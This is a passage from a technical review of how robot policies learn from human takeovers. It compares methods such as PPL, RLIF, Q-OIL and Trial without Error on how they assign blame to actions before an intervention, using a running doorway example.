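Overestimating the delay puts the blame on harmless steps before the mistake. For example, if an engineer assumes a delay of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for the takeover at step 30, TAMER's formula spreads all of the blame evenly over steps 5 to 14, when the robot was approaching the door correctly, and puts none on the wrong turn.

Backtracking causes a different problem. With M at 20, the rewritten steering starts to change gradually at step 10 and is about 10 degrees left by step 19. The policy therefore learns to start turning before it reaches the doorway and may hit the wall beside it.

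With LfDI, reporting too high a level for a takeover creates false comparisons. Suppose a supervisor takes over at level 1 but reports level 3. The system then ranks that stretch as worse than every uninterrupted stretch at tolerance 3 or below, including some with worse mistakes that a more tolerant supervisor let pass. Reporting too low a level only removes valid comparisons, so a supervisor who cannot decide between two levels for a takeover should choose the lower one. For uninterrupted stretches, the riskier error is setting the tolerance too low, which makes them look safer than they were.

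An engineer using ordinary good and bad labels can leave the uncertain steps unlabeled. If the lag was probably between 5 and 15 steps, the engineer can mark steps 25 to 29 as bad, leave steps 15 to 24 unlabeled, and mark steps 0 to 14 as good. This avoids marking harmless steps as bad or the wrong turn as good. But the wrong turn gets no label, so the system needs another way to connect it to the trouble that followed.

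### Relabelling without an estimate

Another approach avoids the delay altogether by using the actions a better policy would have taken. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, save a copy of the policy after each round of training. They run later copies on the observations from earlier runs, and if enough of them agree, the newest copy's action becomes the new target. At step 20, a policy that has since learned to get through the doorway would output the correct turn, however late the original takeover came.

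Copies of the same policy can share a mistake, so Li and colleagues let the new policy take any action that is no farther from the proposed action than the robot's original action was. If the robot steered 20 degrees right and the later copies propose 10 degrees left, anything between 20 degrees right and 40 degrees left is acceptable. Combining the ranges from many similar situations narrows the choice. In simulation, the policy succeeded at an assembly task 98.9% of the time with these ranges and 36.3% of the time when it had to match the proposals almost exactly.

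The method succeeded in 80% of 20 trials on a real tomato-picking robot, compared with 40% for a policy trained only on complete stretches of human action. A version that also used shorter pieces of human action, but no relabelling, reached 60%.

The same experiments are evidence against discarding a window and imitating the rest, as Liu and colleagues do. In simulation, a version of that rule did worse than learning from corrections alone on all five tasks when each method collected its own data, and on four of the five when all methods used the same data. The robot's uninterrupted actions evidently included many that were not worth copying. Late takeovers were probably only part of the reason, because the simulated teacher stepped in as soon as it noticed that the robot's action differed enough from its own, and could be late only when it had not been monitoring.

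Relabelling also depends on the training data containing the correct turn. If every supervisor waits until step 34 and then only steers away from the stair, later policies may never learn the turn, and their agreement at step 20 could repeat the original mistake.

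## Marking states the robot never reached when the takeover came early

When the supervisor takes over at step 17, there is no lag to estimate because the policy has not yet made its mistake, which would have come three steps later. The methods for late takeovers all search the steps the robot has already driven, so they cannot find it. Some researchers therefore treat the takeover as an objection to what the robot was about to do.

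### A choice between two futures

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. A person watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing. If they do nothing, the robot carries out its planned trajectory. If they switch it off at step t, the trajectory is the same up to t, and then the robot stays where it is until time runs out. With r as the reward of a whole trajectory by the person's own standards, the model is

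P(off) = e^{β r(stop)} / (e^{β r(stop)} + e^{β r(continue)})

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A robot that has been switched off can then favour reward functions under which stopping was worth more than continuing.

Both trajectories share steps 0 to 16. If a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, these steps add the same amount to both options and cancel out. Suppose standing still at step 17 is worth 0, the rest of the planned run is worth −3 because it ends in a fall, and β is 1. The chance of a stop is then about 95% whether the approach to the door was worth 5 or −50, so on this model the stop is no evidence against steps 0 to 16.

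The shared past also cancels out of the comparison when the takeover comes late. If the human stops the robot at step 30, the comparison is between standing near the stair and falling down it. The wrong turn at step 20 happened in both cases, so an engineer needs a further assumption, such as a lag or a window, to connect the stop to the turn. If the human takes over at step 17, the turn is still part of the future the human rejected, so the engineer instead needs a forecast of what the robot would have done.

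Jeon and colleagues warn that a learning system may wrongly guess which options a person is choosing between. The doorway supervisor who does nothing at step 5 can still step in later, so they are not choosing the fall. A model with only two options would treat their inaction as approval of the whole planned run. A supervisor who takes the controls is comparing the robot's plan with their own driving, which may be much better than standing still.

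There is also evidence that the steps before a takeover contain information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by the 120 people who had watched a robot arm put shapes into holes. One model learned that the corrected movement was better than the part of the robot's plan it replaced. Another learned that each step before the correction was worse than the previous one. The first model was better at inferring the person's goal, and the second was better at predicting when the correction would come, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the first.

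The second model's assumption fits an arm already heading for the wrong hole, where the situation does get worse until someone steps in. At the doorway, it would rank step 16 below step 5, even though the robot moved closer to the door between those steps. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use either model to train a robot, so their study does not show how such rankings would affect a policy.

### The outcome nobody saw

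An early takeover prevents the outcome that would have justified it. The policy's part of the log ends at step 16 whether the robot was about to turn towards the stair or go through the door. Supervisors sometimes step in unnecessarily, as some did in the experiment on robot competency.

Replaying the moment in simulation can sometimes show whether the robot would have failed without the takeover. Without a replay, the takeover is evidence only of what the supervisor expected, and that expectation is only as reliable as their knowledge of the policy. If the supervisor always steps in early, the log also contains no failures, so an engineer cannot use it to check the supervisor's predictions.

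Labeling a state as bad may therefore be wrong if the outcome the supervisor feared would not have happened. The claim that the supervisor preferred one action to another is weaker, and it can be true even when the fear was unfounded.

### Blocking a move before it happens

An early method of learning from prevented actions marked only the action the person stopped as bad. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent about four and a half hours watching a program learn to play Atari games. At each step, the person saw the game and the program's proposed action. If the action would lead to a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers stored every state and proposed action with a label, blocked or not blocked, and trained a neural network called the Blocker to take over the person's job.

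In Pong, the invented catastrophe was the paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. The safe replacement action was always "Up". The label marked moving down from a particular position as bad, but the position itself was still acceptable.

The overseers stepped in before the paddle reached the danger zone. According to draft text in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the researchers, the closest frame in the training data was at a distance of 20 from the zone. The Blocker therefore had to stop "Down" in a thin strip outside the zone, just above 20 but not much beyond 23. Stopping it farther out would restrict the program for no reason.

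At distances below 20, the Blocker had to extrapolate to positions absent from its training data. It correctly blocked every "Down" move, but also most "Up" moves, which led away from the danger. Evans suggests that people can deliberately block well before an action becomes dangerous, which allows for human error and may make the boundary easier to learn. However, blocking early also gives some harmless moves the same label as catastrophic ones.

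A penalty can also keep the program away from situations the overseer needs to see. In Space Invaders, the program was not supposed to shoot its own barriers. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left one, it stayed to the left of that barrier to avoid the penalty, and for many games it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting the missing examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games in the middle or on the right instead.

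The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but Saunders and colleagues had chosen catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course at the last moment. They point out that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. Each of their labels also applied to a single action, not to the states that a blocked action would have led to.

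### How Predictive Preference Learning works

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) does extend the labels to those states. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, reason that a policy that makes a mistake now will probably make similar ones over the next few steps, so a correction should apply there too. The method works as follows:

1. Every H steps, the policy proposes an action a_n for the current state s. A prediction program calculates where the robot would go if it repeated that action, which gives the path f(s, a_n, H) = (s, s̃₁, …, s̃_H).
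2. The supervisor sees this path on the screen and decides whether to drive for the next H steps.
3. At each step the supervisor drives, the system records their action a_h, gets the policy's proposed action for the same state, and predicts where repeating that action would lead over L steps.
4. The system stores the preference "a_h is better than a_n" for the current state and for each of the L predicted states.
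5. The policy trains on these preferences and on the supervisor's own actions while the run continues.

In the driving tests, H was 10 steps, or one second, and L was 4, so a 10-step takeover produced 50 preferences. The supervisor chose an action in only 10 of the 50 states, and the system relied on the assumption that the same correction would suit the other 40.

Training minimises

loss = −average of log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)) − average of log π(a_h | s)

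π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first average covers all the stored preferences, including those in predicted states, and it falls as the policy favours the human's action over its own more strongly. With β at 0.1, as Cai and colleagues set it, a preference adds 0.95 to the loss if the policy favours its own action by 100 to 1, 0.69 if it favours neither, and 0.49 if it favours the human's action by 100 to 1. The second average is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss on the states where the supervisor drove.

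### Why L should be neither short nor long

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained policy π_n can be than the human policy π_h. If J is the total discounted reward a policy can expect, then for a small enough β

J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The gap depends on three errors:

- **ε, the training error:** how much higher the policy's loss on the stored preferences is than the human policy's would be.
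- **δ_pref, the label error:** how far the stored pairs of actions differ from those the system would get by asking the human and the policy in the predicted state itself.
- **δ_dist, the coverage error:** how far the states in the stored preferences differ from those the policy visits when it drives alone.

A longer L adds more of the states the policy is heading for, including risky ones the supervisor never let it reach, which should reduce the coverage error. But the supervisor chose a_h for the current state. Steering hard left may be correct now but wrong ten steps later, so the label error grows with L.

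The theorem does not contain L, so this trade-off is an argument about how L affects the two errors. The bound is useful for seeing which errors matter, but an engineer cannot calculate the best L from it and has to find it by trial. The full version of the bound also has a remainder that grows with β and stays above zero even if all three errors vanish.

In the driving simulator, success rose as the horizon L went from 2 to 4 and fell for longer horizons. The best value was 4, or 0.4 seconds of driving, after both 10,000 and 15,000 training steps. For a robot arm placing a metal ring over a peg, the researchers used an L of 6.

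In another test, with a trained network in place of the human, the full method succeeded in 81% of runs. Behaviour cloning on the expert's real steps alone succeeded in 42%. When the policy instead imitated the expert's actions in the predicted states, without comparing them with its own, it succeeded in only 36%. The expert's action is evidently a poor target to copy in a state several steps ahead, but knowing that it is better than the policy's intended action is still useful.

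### Results with human drivers

Five university students with driving licences and experience of video games supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. The researchers told them to step in only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. After 10,000 steps of training, the policies drove alone on test roads they had not seen:

| Method | Successful runs | Steps driven by the supervisor |
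|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 2,900 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46% | 4,900 |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 45% | 3,200 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 23% | 5,200 |
| EIL | 1% | 6,900 |

Proxy Value Propagation learns a value function from takeovers, Thrifty-DAgger lets the robot decide when to ask for help, and Intervention Weighted Regression imitates the supervisor. Human drivers succeeded in 95% of runs. PPL training took about 12 minutes in total, and its supervisors drove less than those of any other method in the table.

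Because the network expert followed the same takeover rule for every method, the tests with it are more informative than EIL's 1%, which looks like strong evidence against marking the steps before an early takeover. The network took over whenever the forecast contained a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. EIL reached 11% in these tests, while PPL reached 80% with fewer steps. But in a simulated table-wiping task with an arm, where the expert also acted on forecasts, EIL reached 53%, about the same as the other rivals. Early takeovers may therefore have hurt EIL in the car, but they cannot fully explain its low scores there.

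Cai and colleagues also added random noise to the predicted states, again with networks as experts. In driving and table wiping, PPL still did better than every other method tested when the noise was a quarter of the size of the state. In the ring task, it did so only with noise up to an eighth of the state's size.

All of these experiments were in simulation, including those with human drivers. The method also assumes that the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately.

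### The takeover at step 17

Suppose the doorway supervisor takes over at step 17 and drives for ten steps, with L at 4. At step 17, the policy correctly proposes going straight ahead. The forecast repeats this action, so the predicted states for steps 18 to 21 lie on a straight line and don't include the wrong turn due at step 20. The screen would show no warning about the stair. The supervisor took over because they had seen the robot misjudge the doorway before.

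The system stores a preference for the state at step 17 and for the four predicted states. The supervisor is also driving straight ahead, so the supervisor's action is almost identical to the robot's and the preferences have almost no effect. The same happens at steps 18 and 19. A ten-step window would have marked ten steps of good driving as bad, whereas PPL does not mark the approach as bad.

At step 20, the supervisor turns left through the door, where the policy would have turned right. The system stores "left is better than right" for that state and for four predicted states on the way to the stair. This marks the wrong turn as bad even though the robot never made it. It works only if the supervisor is still driving at step 20. If they hand back control at step 19 or only press an emergency stop, the system has no human action to compare with the turn.

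For the takeovers at steps 22, 30 and 34, all of PPL's marks fall after the wrong turn at step 20. PPL may still teach the robot to steer away from the stair in those cases. A backward window has the opposite limitation, since it can mark the turn after a late takeover but never after the one at step 17.

A wrong forecast can do more damage if the supervisor believes it. The straight line on the screen continues past the door into a wall, so a supervisor who trusts it may steer left at step 17. The system then stores "left is better than straight ahead" for steps 17 to 21. This is right for the last two states, where the robot should turn left, but wrong for the first three. The policy could learn to turn too early and hit the wall beside the door.

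The noise tests do not cover this kind of error, because random noise shifts predictions in different directions, while a forecast that repeats one action is wrong in the same way at every bend. The simpler of the two prediction programs that Cai and colleagues tested also assumes that all other traffic stands still, so a car pulling away can look like an obstacle. The success rate in the driving tests was still 78% with this program, compared with 81% with the full simulator.

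### Early takeovers on real robots

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real robot arms with a more accurate forecast. The policies plan 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and a headset shows the operator the planned path in the room. At the doorway, a plan made at step 17 would already include the wrong turn.

During a takeover, the policy still generates a new plan every ten steps. The system pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same state, so it does not have to assume that a correction also suits a predicted state. It treats the plan displayed when the operator lets go as accepted and does not use it as a bad example. The drawback is that each preference covers 30 actions without identifying which of them mattered, so this has to be inferred during training.

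The researchers collected five episodes with early corrections and five with late ones for each task. They then trained policies either on the preferences or by imitating the corrections alone. The mixed data consisted of two early episodes and three late ones. Each figure is the success rate over 25 trials:

| Task | Preferences: early | Preferences: late | Preferences: mixed | Imitation: early | Imitation: late | Imitation: mixed |
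|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 48% | 16% | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 68% | 36% | 20% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 52% | 24% | 0% | 28% | 24% | 36% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 40% | 16% | 12% | 36% | 20% | 60% |

With preference training, early corrections did better than late ones on all four tasks, although the banana task differed by only two trials. With imitation training, early corrections had no consistent advantage. Stepping in early therefore seems to help most when the training also uses the plan that the operator rejected. Policies trained on late corrections also made about ten times as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong.

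The early and late corrections differed in more than timing, because operators wore the headset only when making early ones. Operators without it could also step in when an error merely looked likely, so some of the "late" corrections may have been early.

Preference training on a mix of early and late takeovers did worse than on either kind alone, while imitation did better. This matters because an ordinary log usually contains both kinds. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the result. One possibility is that early corrections favour moving ahead and late ones favour backing away, so the preferences conflict in similar-looking states. Until the cause is known, an engineer who wants to train on rejected plans should first separate the early takeovers from the late ones. If that is not possible, imitating the corrections is the safer choice.

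## Letting a learned value function pass the blame backward

Most of the rules so far need someone to decide how far back the marks should go, or to predict what the robot was about to do. An engineer can avoid both by penalising only the takeover. A value function then learns which earlier actions tend to lead to takeovers, just as it would for collisions. Wu and colleagues combined such a penalty with ordinary rewards, but a later method uses takeovers as the only reward signal.

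### Reinforcement learning from takeovers alone

It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision, which is a poor habit for the car to copy. Their method, RLIF, therefore learns from when the supervisor steps in and does not require the supervisor to drive well afterwards. It works in rounds:

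1. The policy drives while a supervisor watches. The supervisor can take over at any time, drive for a few steps and hand back control.
2. If a takeover begins at step t, the system gives step t − 1, the policy's last, a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0, including the supervisor's own.
3. The system adds all the steps to its data, which can start with a few demonstrations that also have rewards of 0.
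4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn the highest total reward, which here means causing the fewest takeovers.

The last stage relies on the Bellman update, the standard way to learn a value function from single steps. Suppose action a took the robot from state s to state s′ and earned reward r. The update moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′ available in s′

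An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A robot arm has too many possible movements to compare them all, so the algorithm Luo and colleagues use replaces that best value with the value of actions the current policy would choose. The two values should get closer as the policy improves.

### The doorway with a discount of 0.9

For the takeover at step 30, the penalty of −1 goes to step 29. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the supervisor's recovery leads to no further takeovers, so the state at step 30 is worth 0. The first update gives step 29 a value of −1. The second gives step 28 a value of −0.9, because it leads to a state worth −1. After ten updates the penalty reaches the wrong turn at step 20, which gets −0.9⁹, or about −0.39. The wrong turn gets −0.9¹³, or about −0.25, for the takeover at step 34, and −0.9 for the takeover at step 22.

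The penalty does not stop at the wrong turn. If the data contain only this run, step 19 gets −0.35 and step 10 gets −0.14, so the approach looks bad too, as it would with a long window. The maximum in the update can correct this. Once the data also include a run that turns left through the door without a takeover, the best action at step 20 is worth 0. Step 19 then leads to a state worth 0, and so does every step before it:

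| Step and action | Value from the run with a takeover at step 30 | Value after adding a run through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 10, approaching | −0.14 | 0 |
| 19, approaching | −0.35 | 0 |
| 20, turning the wrong way | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 20, turning left through the door | Unknown | 0 |
| 25, heading for the stair | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| 29, heading for the stair | −1 | −1 |

The policy now has a reason to turn left, although nobody marked the wrong turn or estimated the lag. The same happens with the takeover at step 34, where a ten-step window would have trained the policy to accept the wrong turn. If the robot has never made the successful turn, the supervisor can provide the missing example by driving through the door, because RLIF also stores the supervisor's steps.

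The discount factor γ still limits how far back the blame can go. With γ at 0.9, a takeover 100 steps after the error would give the error a value of about −0.00003, too small for a neural network to pick out. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which would give it a value of about −0.37. An engineer therefore needs a γ close to 1 if they expect supervisors to wait a long time, as the operator did who gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds.

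The −0.39 also assumes that the robot cannot prevent the takeover once it has turned the wrong way. If it could turn around at step 28 and the supervisor then left it alone, the best action at step 28 would be worth 0, and the value of the wrong turn would also rise to 0. RLIF gives no reward for finishing quickly, so the policy could keep turning the wrong way and correcting itself at the last moment. A supervisor who takes over at step 22 gives the robot much less time to do this.

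### A supervisor who always steps in at step 17

The takeover at step 17 puts the penalty on step 16, even though that step is part of a sound approach. Suppose the supervisor takes over there on every run, whatever the robot is about to do. Every route through the doorway then includes a penalty, and no successful run can raise the values of the steps leading up to it. Step 16 is worth −1, step 10 is worth −0.53 and step 0 is worth −0.19. Stopping short of the door is worth 0 unless the supervisor objects to that too, so the policy learns to stay away from the door. Learning the correct turn would not help, because the supervisor takes over before the robot can make it.

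A value function averages the penalties, so even occasional takeovers at this point can do harm. If the supervisor stepped in at step 17 on one run in five and never interrupted a robot that stopped short, step 16 would be worth −0.2 on average, less than the 0 for stopping. With pooled window labels, the four uninterrupted runs would outweigh the fifth.

### When the blame lands on the right action

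Luo and colleagues assume a supervisor whose takeovers depend on the quality of the robot's current action:

Pr(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, a_sup) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a is the robot's action, a_sup is the action the supervisor would take, and Q_ref is the supervisor's judgement of how good each action is. The supervisor usually steps in when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than δ. With β at 0.95, the value used in the simulations, a good action still leads to a takeover 5% of the time. These unnecessary takeovers do little harm because they are equally likely everywhere, whereas a supervisor who distrusts one particular doorway would take over more often there.

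Under this assumption, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V\* − V ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_sup) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, and V is the value of the trained policy. V_sup is the value of the supervisor's own driving, and V_ref is the value of the policy behind their judgement. The error ε measures how often the trained policy's actions differ from those of the supervisor's two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only V_sup, so if a supervisor judges better than they drive, RLIF can in principle learn a better policy than they could demonstrate.

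The value function can assign blame correctly only if a takeover is predictable from the robot's current state and action, and depends on the action itself. The supervisor who always steps in at step 17 is perfectly predictable but fails the second condition, since they interrupt an approach they would have made themselves.

The first part fails when supervisors base their decisions on recent history, as the participants in *Q-OIL* did. Suppose the doorway robot hovers in front of the door for ten steps, then makes the correct turn just as the supervisor loses patience, so the penalty falls on the turn. Another robot could make the same turn from the same position without hovering and get no penalty. The value function receives the same state and action in both cases, so it learns the average of the two outcomes. Adding the last few steps to the state would distinguish the two cases, but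 it would not capture what a supervisor remembers from earlier runs.

A supervisor's delay does less damage if the mistake still shows in the states that follow it. At step 29 the robot is heading for the stair because of what it did at step 20, and the states in between connect the two. But if the robot swerved at step 12 and straightened up by step 14, and a slow supervisor took over at step 16, the penalty would fall on ordinary driving at step 15. Nothing in that state would reveal the swerve, so the update would pass the blame to the states and actions that usually lead there, most of which are harmless.

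The procedure also differs from the assumption by one step. In the formula, the supervisor objects to the action the robot is about to take, but RLIF penalises the action before it. If a supervisor foresaw the wrong turn and took over at step 20, RLIF would penalise the action at step 19. An engineer whose log includes the policy's proposed actions could penalise the proposed turn instead, as Saunders and colleagues did with blocked moves in Atari games.

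### How well RLIF worked

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots, with trained policies as supervisors. Takeovers followed the formula above in one version and came at random in another. Each score below is an average over supervisors of three skill levels. Scores for the pen task are success percentages, and scores for the other two tasks use a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

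| Task | RLIF, takeovers based on judgement | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| Hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 |

The timing of takeovers was informative, especially when the supervisor was weak. With the weakest supervisor, the walker scored 103 when takeovers were based on judgement and 19 when they were random. The walker also learned from random takeovers, and its scores of 107, 76 and 19 were close to the supervisors' own scores of about 110, 70 and 20. RLIF probably imitated the supervisor because the policy's steps sometimes earned a penalty and the supervisor's never did.

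The supervisor's judgement mattered more than its driving skill. On the walker, a strong driver with poor judgement produced an average score of 79, though scores varied very widely, and the weakest driver with good judgement produced 103. But every simulated supervisor with judgement satisfied the assumption that takeovers depend on the current state and action. The experiments therefore measure how well RLIF works when that assumption holds, but not how often it holds for human supervisors.

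A human operator supervised a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, or 50 steps, so the penalty never had to propagate back further than that. In *Q-OIL*'s human study, where takeovers were slower and prompted by stalls, RLIF did not learn either task within the time allowed.

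### When a reward for corrections leaks backward

A value function passes rewards backward as well as penalties, which causes problems for methods that reward the supervisor's corrections. *Q-OIL* adds a bonus b to every step on which a human was in control, alongside the ordinary reward for completing the task. The bonus is meant to make the policy try what people did without having to copy it exactly, since their corrections were often poor.

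With a single value function, the bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that led to the takeover. In the takeover at step 30, b is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the supervisor drives for ten steps. Once the policy has learned to act like the supervisor in those states, the bonuses add 0.65 to the value of step 30. Discounted back ten steps, this adds 0.23 to the value of the wrong turn. The left turn through the door leads to no takeover and gets nothing extra, so the bonus encourages the robot to take the wrong turn and be rescued.

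The method prevents this with two value functions, usually called critics. The task critic Q_task learns only from the task reward r, and the optimistic critic Q_opt also includes the bonus:

target for Q_task(s, a) = r + γ × average Q_task(s′, a′)

target for Q_opt(s, a) = r + bonus + γ × average Q_task(s′, a′)

The averages are over the actions a′ that the current policy would choose in s′. Both targets use the task critic for the future, and the task critic contains no bonuses. Each human step therefore gets its own 0.1 and passes none of it back. The policy is trained to maximise

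average Q_opt(s, a) over its own actions + λ × average log π(a | s) over the human's actions

The second term is behaviour cloning, with a weight λ of about 0.1. As takeovers become rarer, bonus steps make up less of the data and the two critics converge. This happens gradually because the old takeovers stay in the data.

The researchers tested the separation on simulated arms with their progress-based model of a supervisor. They varied b from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable across this range with two critics, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. They also trained a simple learner to cross a 20-by-20 grid with help from an unreliable expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With two, the values rose towards the goal and the learner reached it.

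With b at zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning combined with behaviour cloning, so a comparison with that baseline shows what the bonus adds. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, the full method succeeded in 50% of 30 trials and the baseline in none. The full method also needed 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36 for the baseline. On a coffee-bean pouring task, the full method succeeded 70% of the time and the baseline 30%, over only ten trials. These differences are large but come from few training runs.

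For the takeover at step 17, this method has the opposite effect to RLIF. It puts no penalty on the approach, and if the supervisor drives for ten steps, the left turn at step 20 earns a bonus. The method is less helpful after a late takeover, because the bonus goes to the recovery near the stair and only the task reward can mark the wrong turn as a mistake. The method also cannot use a bare emergency stop.

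The separation is not quite complete in practice. A neural network gives similar values to similar states, so some of the bonus at step 30 can still spill over to step 29, where the robot is in nearly the same place.

### Crediting only the steps after the last takeover

The task reward can also go to the wrong steps. If a supervisor rescues the robot and the run succeeds, a system that credits the whole run will also credit the wrong turn before the rescue. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for robots whose policies take camera images and written instructions as input. If nobody took over, its method labels every step with the run's outcome. Otherwise, only the policy's steps after the last takeover get that label.

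Suppose the supervisor takes over at step 30, returns the robot to the approach and hands back control at step 45, and the robot then gets through the door. The method labels steps 45 onward as successful but leaves steps 0 to 29 unlabelled, so the wrong turn gets neither credit nor blame. The method can learn that the turn was bad only from runs in which the robot turned the wrong way and nobody rescued it. Fang and colleagues had such runs because their operators stepped in on only about half of the failures. Letting failures run is acceptable when a robot fails to close a pencil pouch, but not when it falls down a stair.

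The labels train two value functions. One estimates the probability p that the robot will succeed from a given state, and the other estimates how many steps it still needs, as a negative number V_e. From these, Fang and colleagues calculate how much each step helped:

A_v = change in the log-odds of success

A_e = −1 + V_e(next state) − V_e(current state)

weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p) × A_v + p × A_e)

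A_e is zero if the robot got one step closer to finishing and −1 if it made no progress. The weight, which lies between 0 and 2 before a final rescaling, sets how strongly the policy imitates that step. When success is doubtful, the weight depends mostly on whether the step made success more likely, but as success becomes nearly certain, it depends mostly on speed. For example, a step that raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 without bringing the robot closer to finishing has a weight of 1.20 if the probability of success, p, is 0.2, but only 0.31 if p is 0.9.

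Steps from failed runs get a weight of zero, so failures affect the value functions but don't directly push the policy away from any action. Human steps never get an outcome label. The policy imitates them, and those that ended in success also help train the estimate of the steps remaining.

After several rounds of the extra training, success on three tasks with a two-armed robot rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%, over 50 trials each. Fang and colleagues did not test the crediting rule by itself. The closest comparison is with a method that credited whole runs, but that method also used a different value function and discarded steps below a threshold instead of weighting them. According to the data collection protocol, operators who took over also finished the task, so those runs have no later policy steps to label, and in them the rule only keeps the rescue from counting as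 the policy's success.

### Predicting the takeover itself

Another approach is to learn a proxy value function, which stands in for the missing task reward and estimates how strongly a supervisor would object to an action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses one to decide when a robot should ask for help. For each state in which the expert drove, the system sets the value of the expert's action to −1. If the current policy would do something clearly different there, the system sets the value of the policy's action to +1. High values therefore mean that a takeover is likely.

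These labels cover only states in which the expert drove. To reach the others, the system applies a Bellman update without a reward, a step taken from Proxy Value Propagation:

target for Q(s, a) = γ × max Q(s′, a′)

After the takeover at step 22, the policy's action at that step gets +1, because the policy would continue towards the stair while the supervisor turns back. With γ at 0.9, the update assigns 0.81 to the wrong turn and 0.73 to the sound approach at step 19. In RLIF, a successful left turn removes the blame from the approach, because the maximum selects the best next action. Here the maximum selects the action marked as worst, so the approach keeps its 0.73 for as long as the wrong turn has a high value.

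That is useful for an alarm, because the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Used as a penalty, it would discourage the robot from approaching the door. The method avoids this by training the policy only to imitate the expert's actions and using the proxy values only to request help. In a driving simulator, policies trained this way succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 57% when the system did not spread the labels to other states. The success rate was 61% when the system used the labels as rewards instead of setting the values directly. The expert was a trained network, so these figures do not show how well the proxy values would match a person's objections.

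### Trusting the corrections and scoring everything else

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned value function to score the policy's steps but not the human's. The system trains robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each step gets a reward of −1, and a run that ends in failure gets a large extra penalty, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps left before success. The system labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, but it always labels human corrections positive. The policy trains on all of this data with the label as an extra input, and the system sets the label to positive when the robot is working.

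A learned value function can expose the wrong turn without anyone marking it by hand. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1. Half the recorded runs turn left at step 20 and finish 20 steps later, while the other half turn the wrong way, need a rescue and finish 40 steps later. The state at step 20 is worth the average, −30. The left turn leads to a state worth −19, so its advantage is −1 − 19 + 30, or +10. The wrong turn leads to a state worth −39, so its advantage is −10. But if every recorded run turned the wrong way, the state at step 20 would be worth −40 and the wrong turn would have an advantage of zero. A mistake that the policy always makes therefore looks average until the data include something better, such as a demonstration.

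The rescue also makes the mistake look less serious than it was. In this example, the wrong turn adds 20 steps, but without the supervisor the robot would have fallen down the stair. *ROVE* (2026), a similar method for humanoid robots, deals with this by adding a penalty of −500 to every run with a takeover, the same as for a failure without one. The steps before the takeover then have low values even if the human finishes the task.

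Treating every correction as good is also a simplification. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent corrections, and that taking over a moving robot is disruptive. Their results do not show how much the rule helped, and some of their successful laundry experiments used no corrections at all. The problem is worse with a humanoid robot, because the operator has to match its whole posture before taking control and may at first hesitate or pull back the robot's hands. *ROVE* therefore puts the penalty at the end of this adjustment instead of at the takeover, so the operator's first awkward movements also get low values.

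The researchers compared the two positions on a whiteboard-wiping task. With the other settings equal, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (65%) when the penalty came after the adjustment and in 10 of 20 (50%) when it came at the takeover, a difference that could easily be chance. They argue that placing the penalty slightly too late is the safer mistake, because it only gives low values to a few good recovery steps. Placing it too early lets the operator's fumbling take on high values from the successful rescue that follows, and their value function exaggerates this error because it is designed to give more weight to the better outcomes in the data.

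## Testing whether the policy avoids harmless states or still fails

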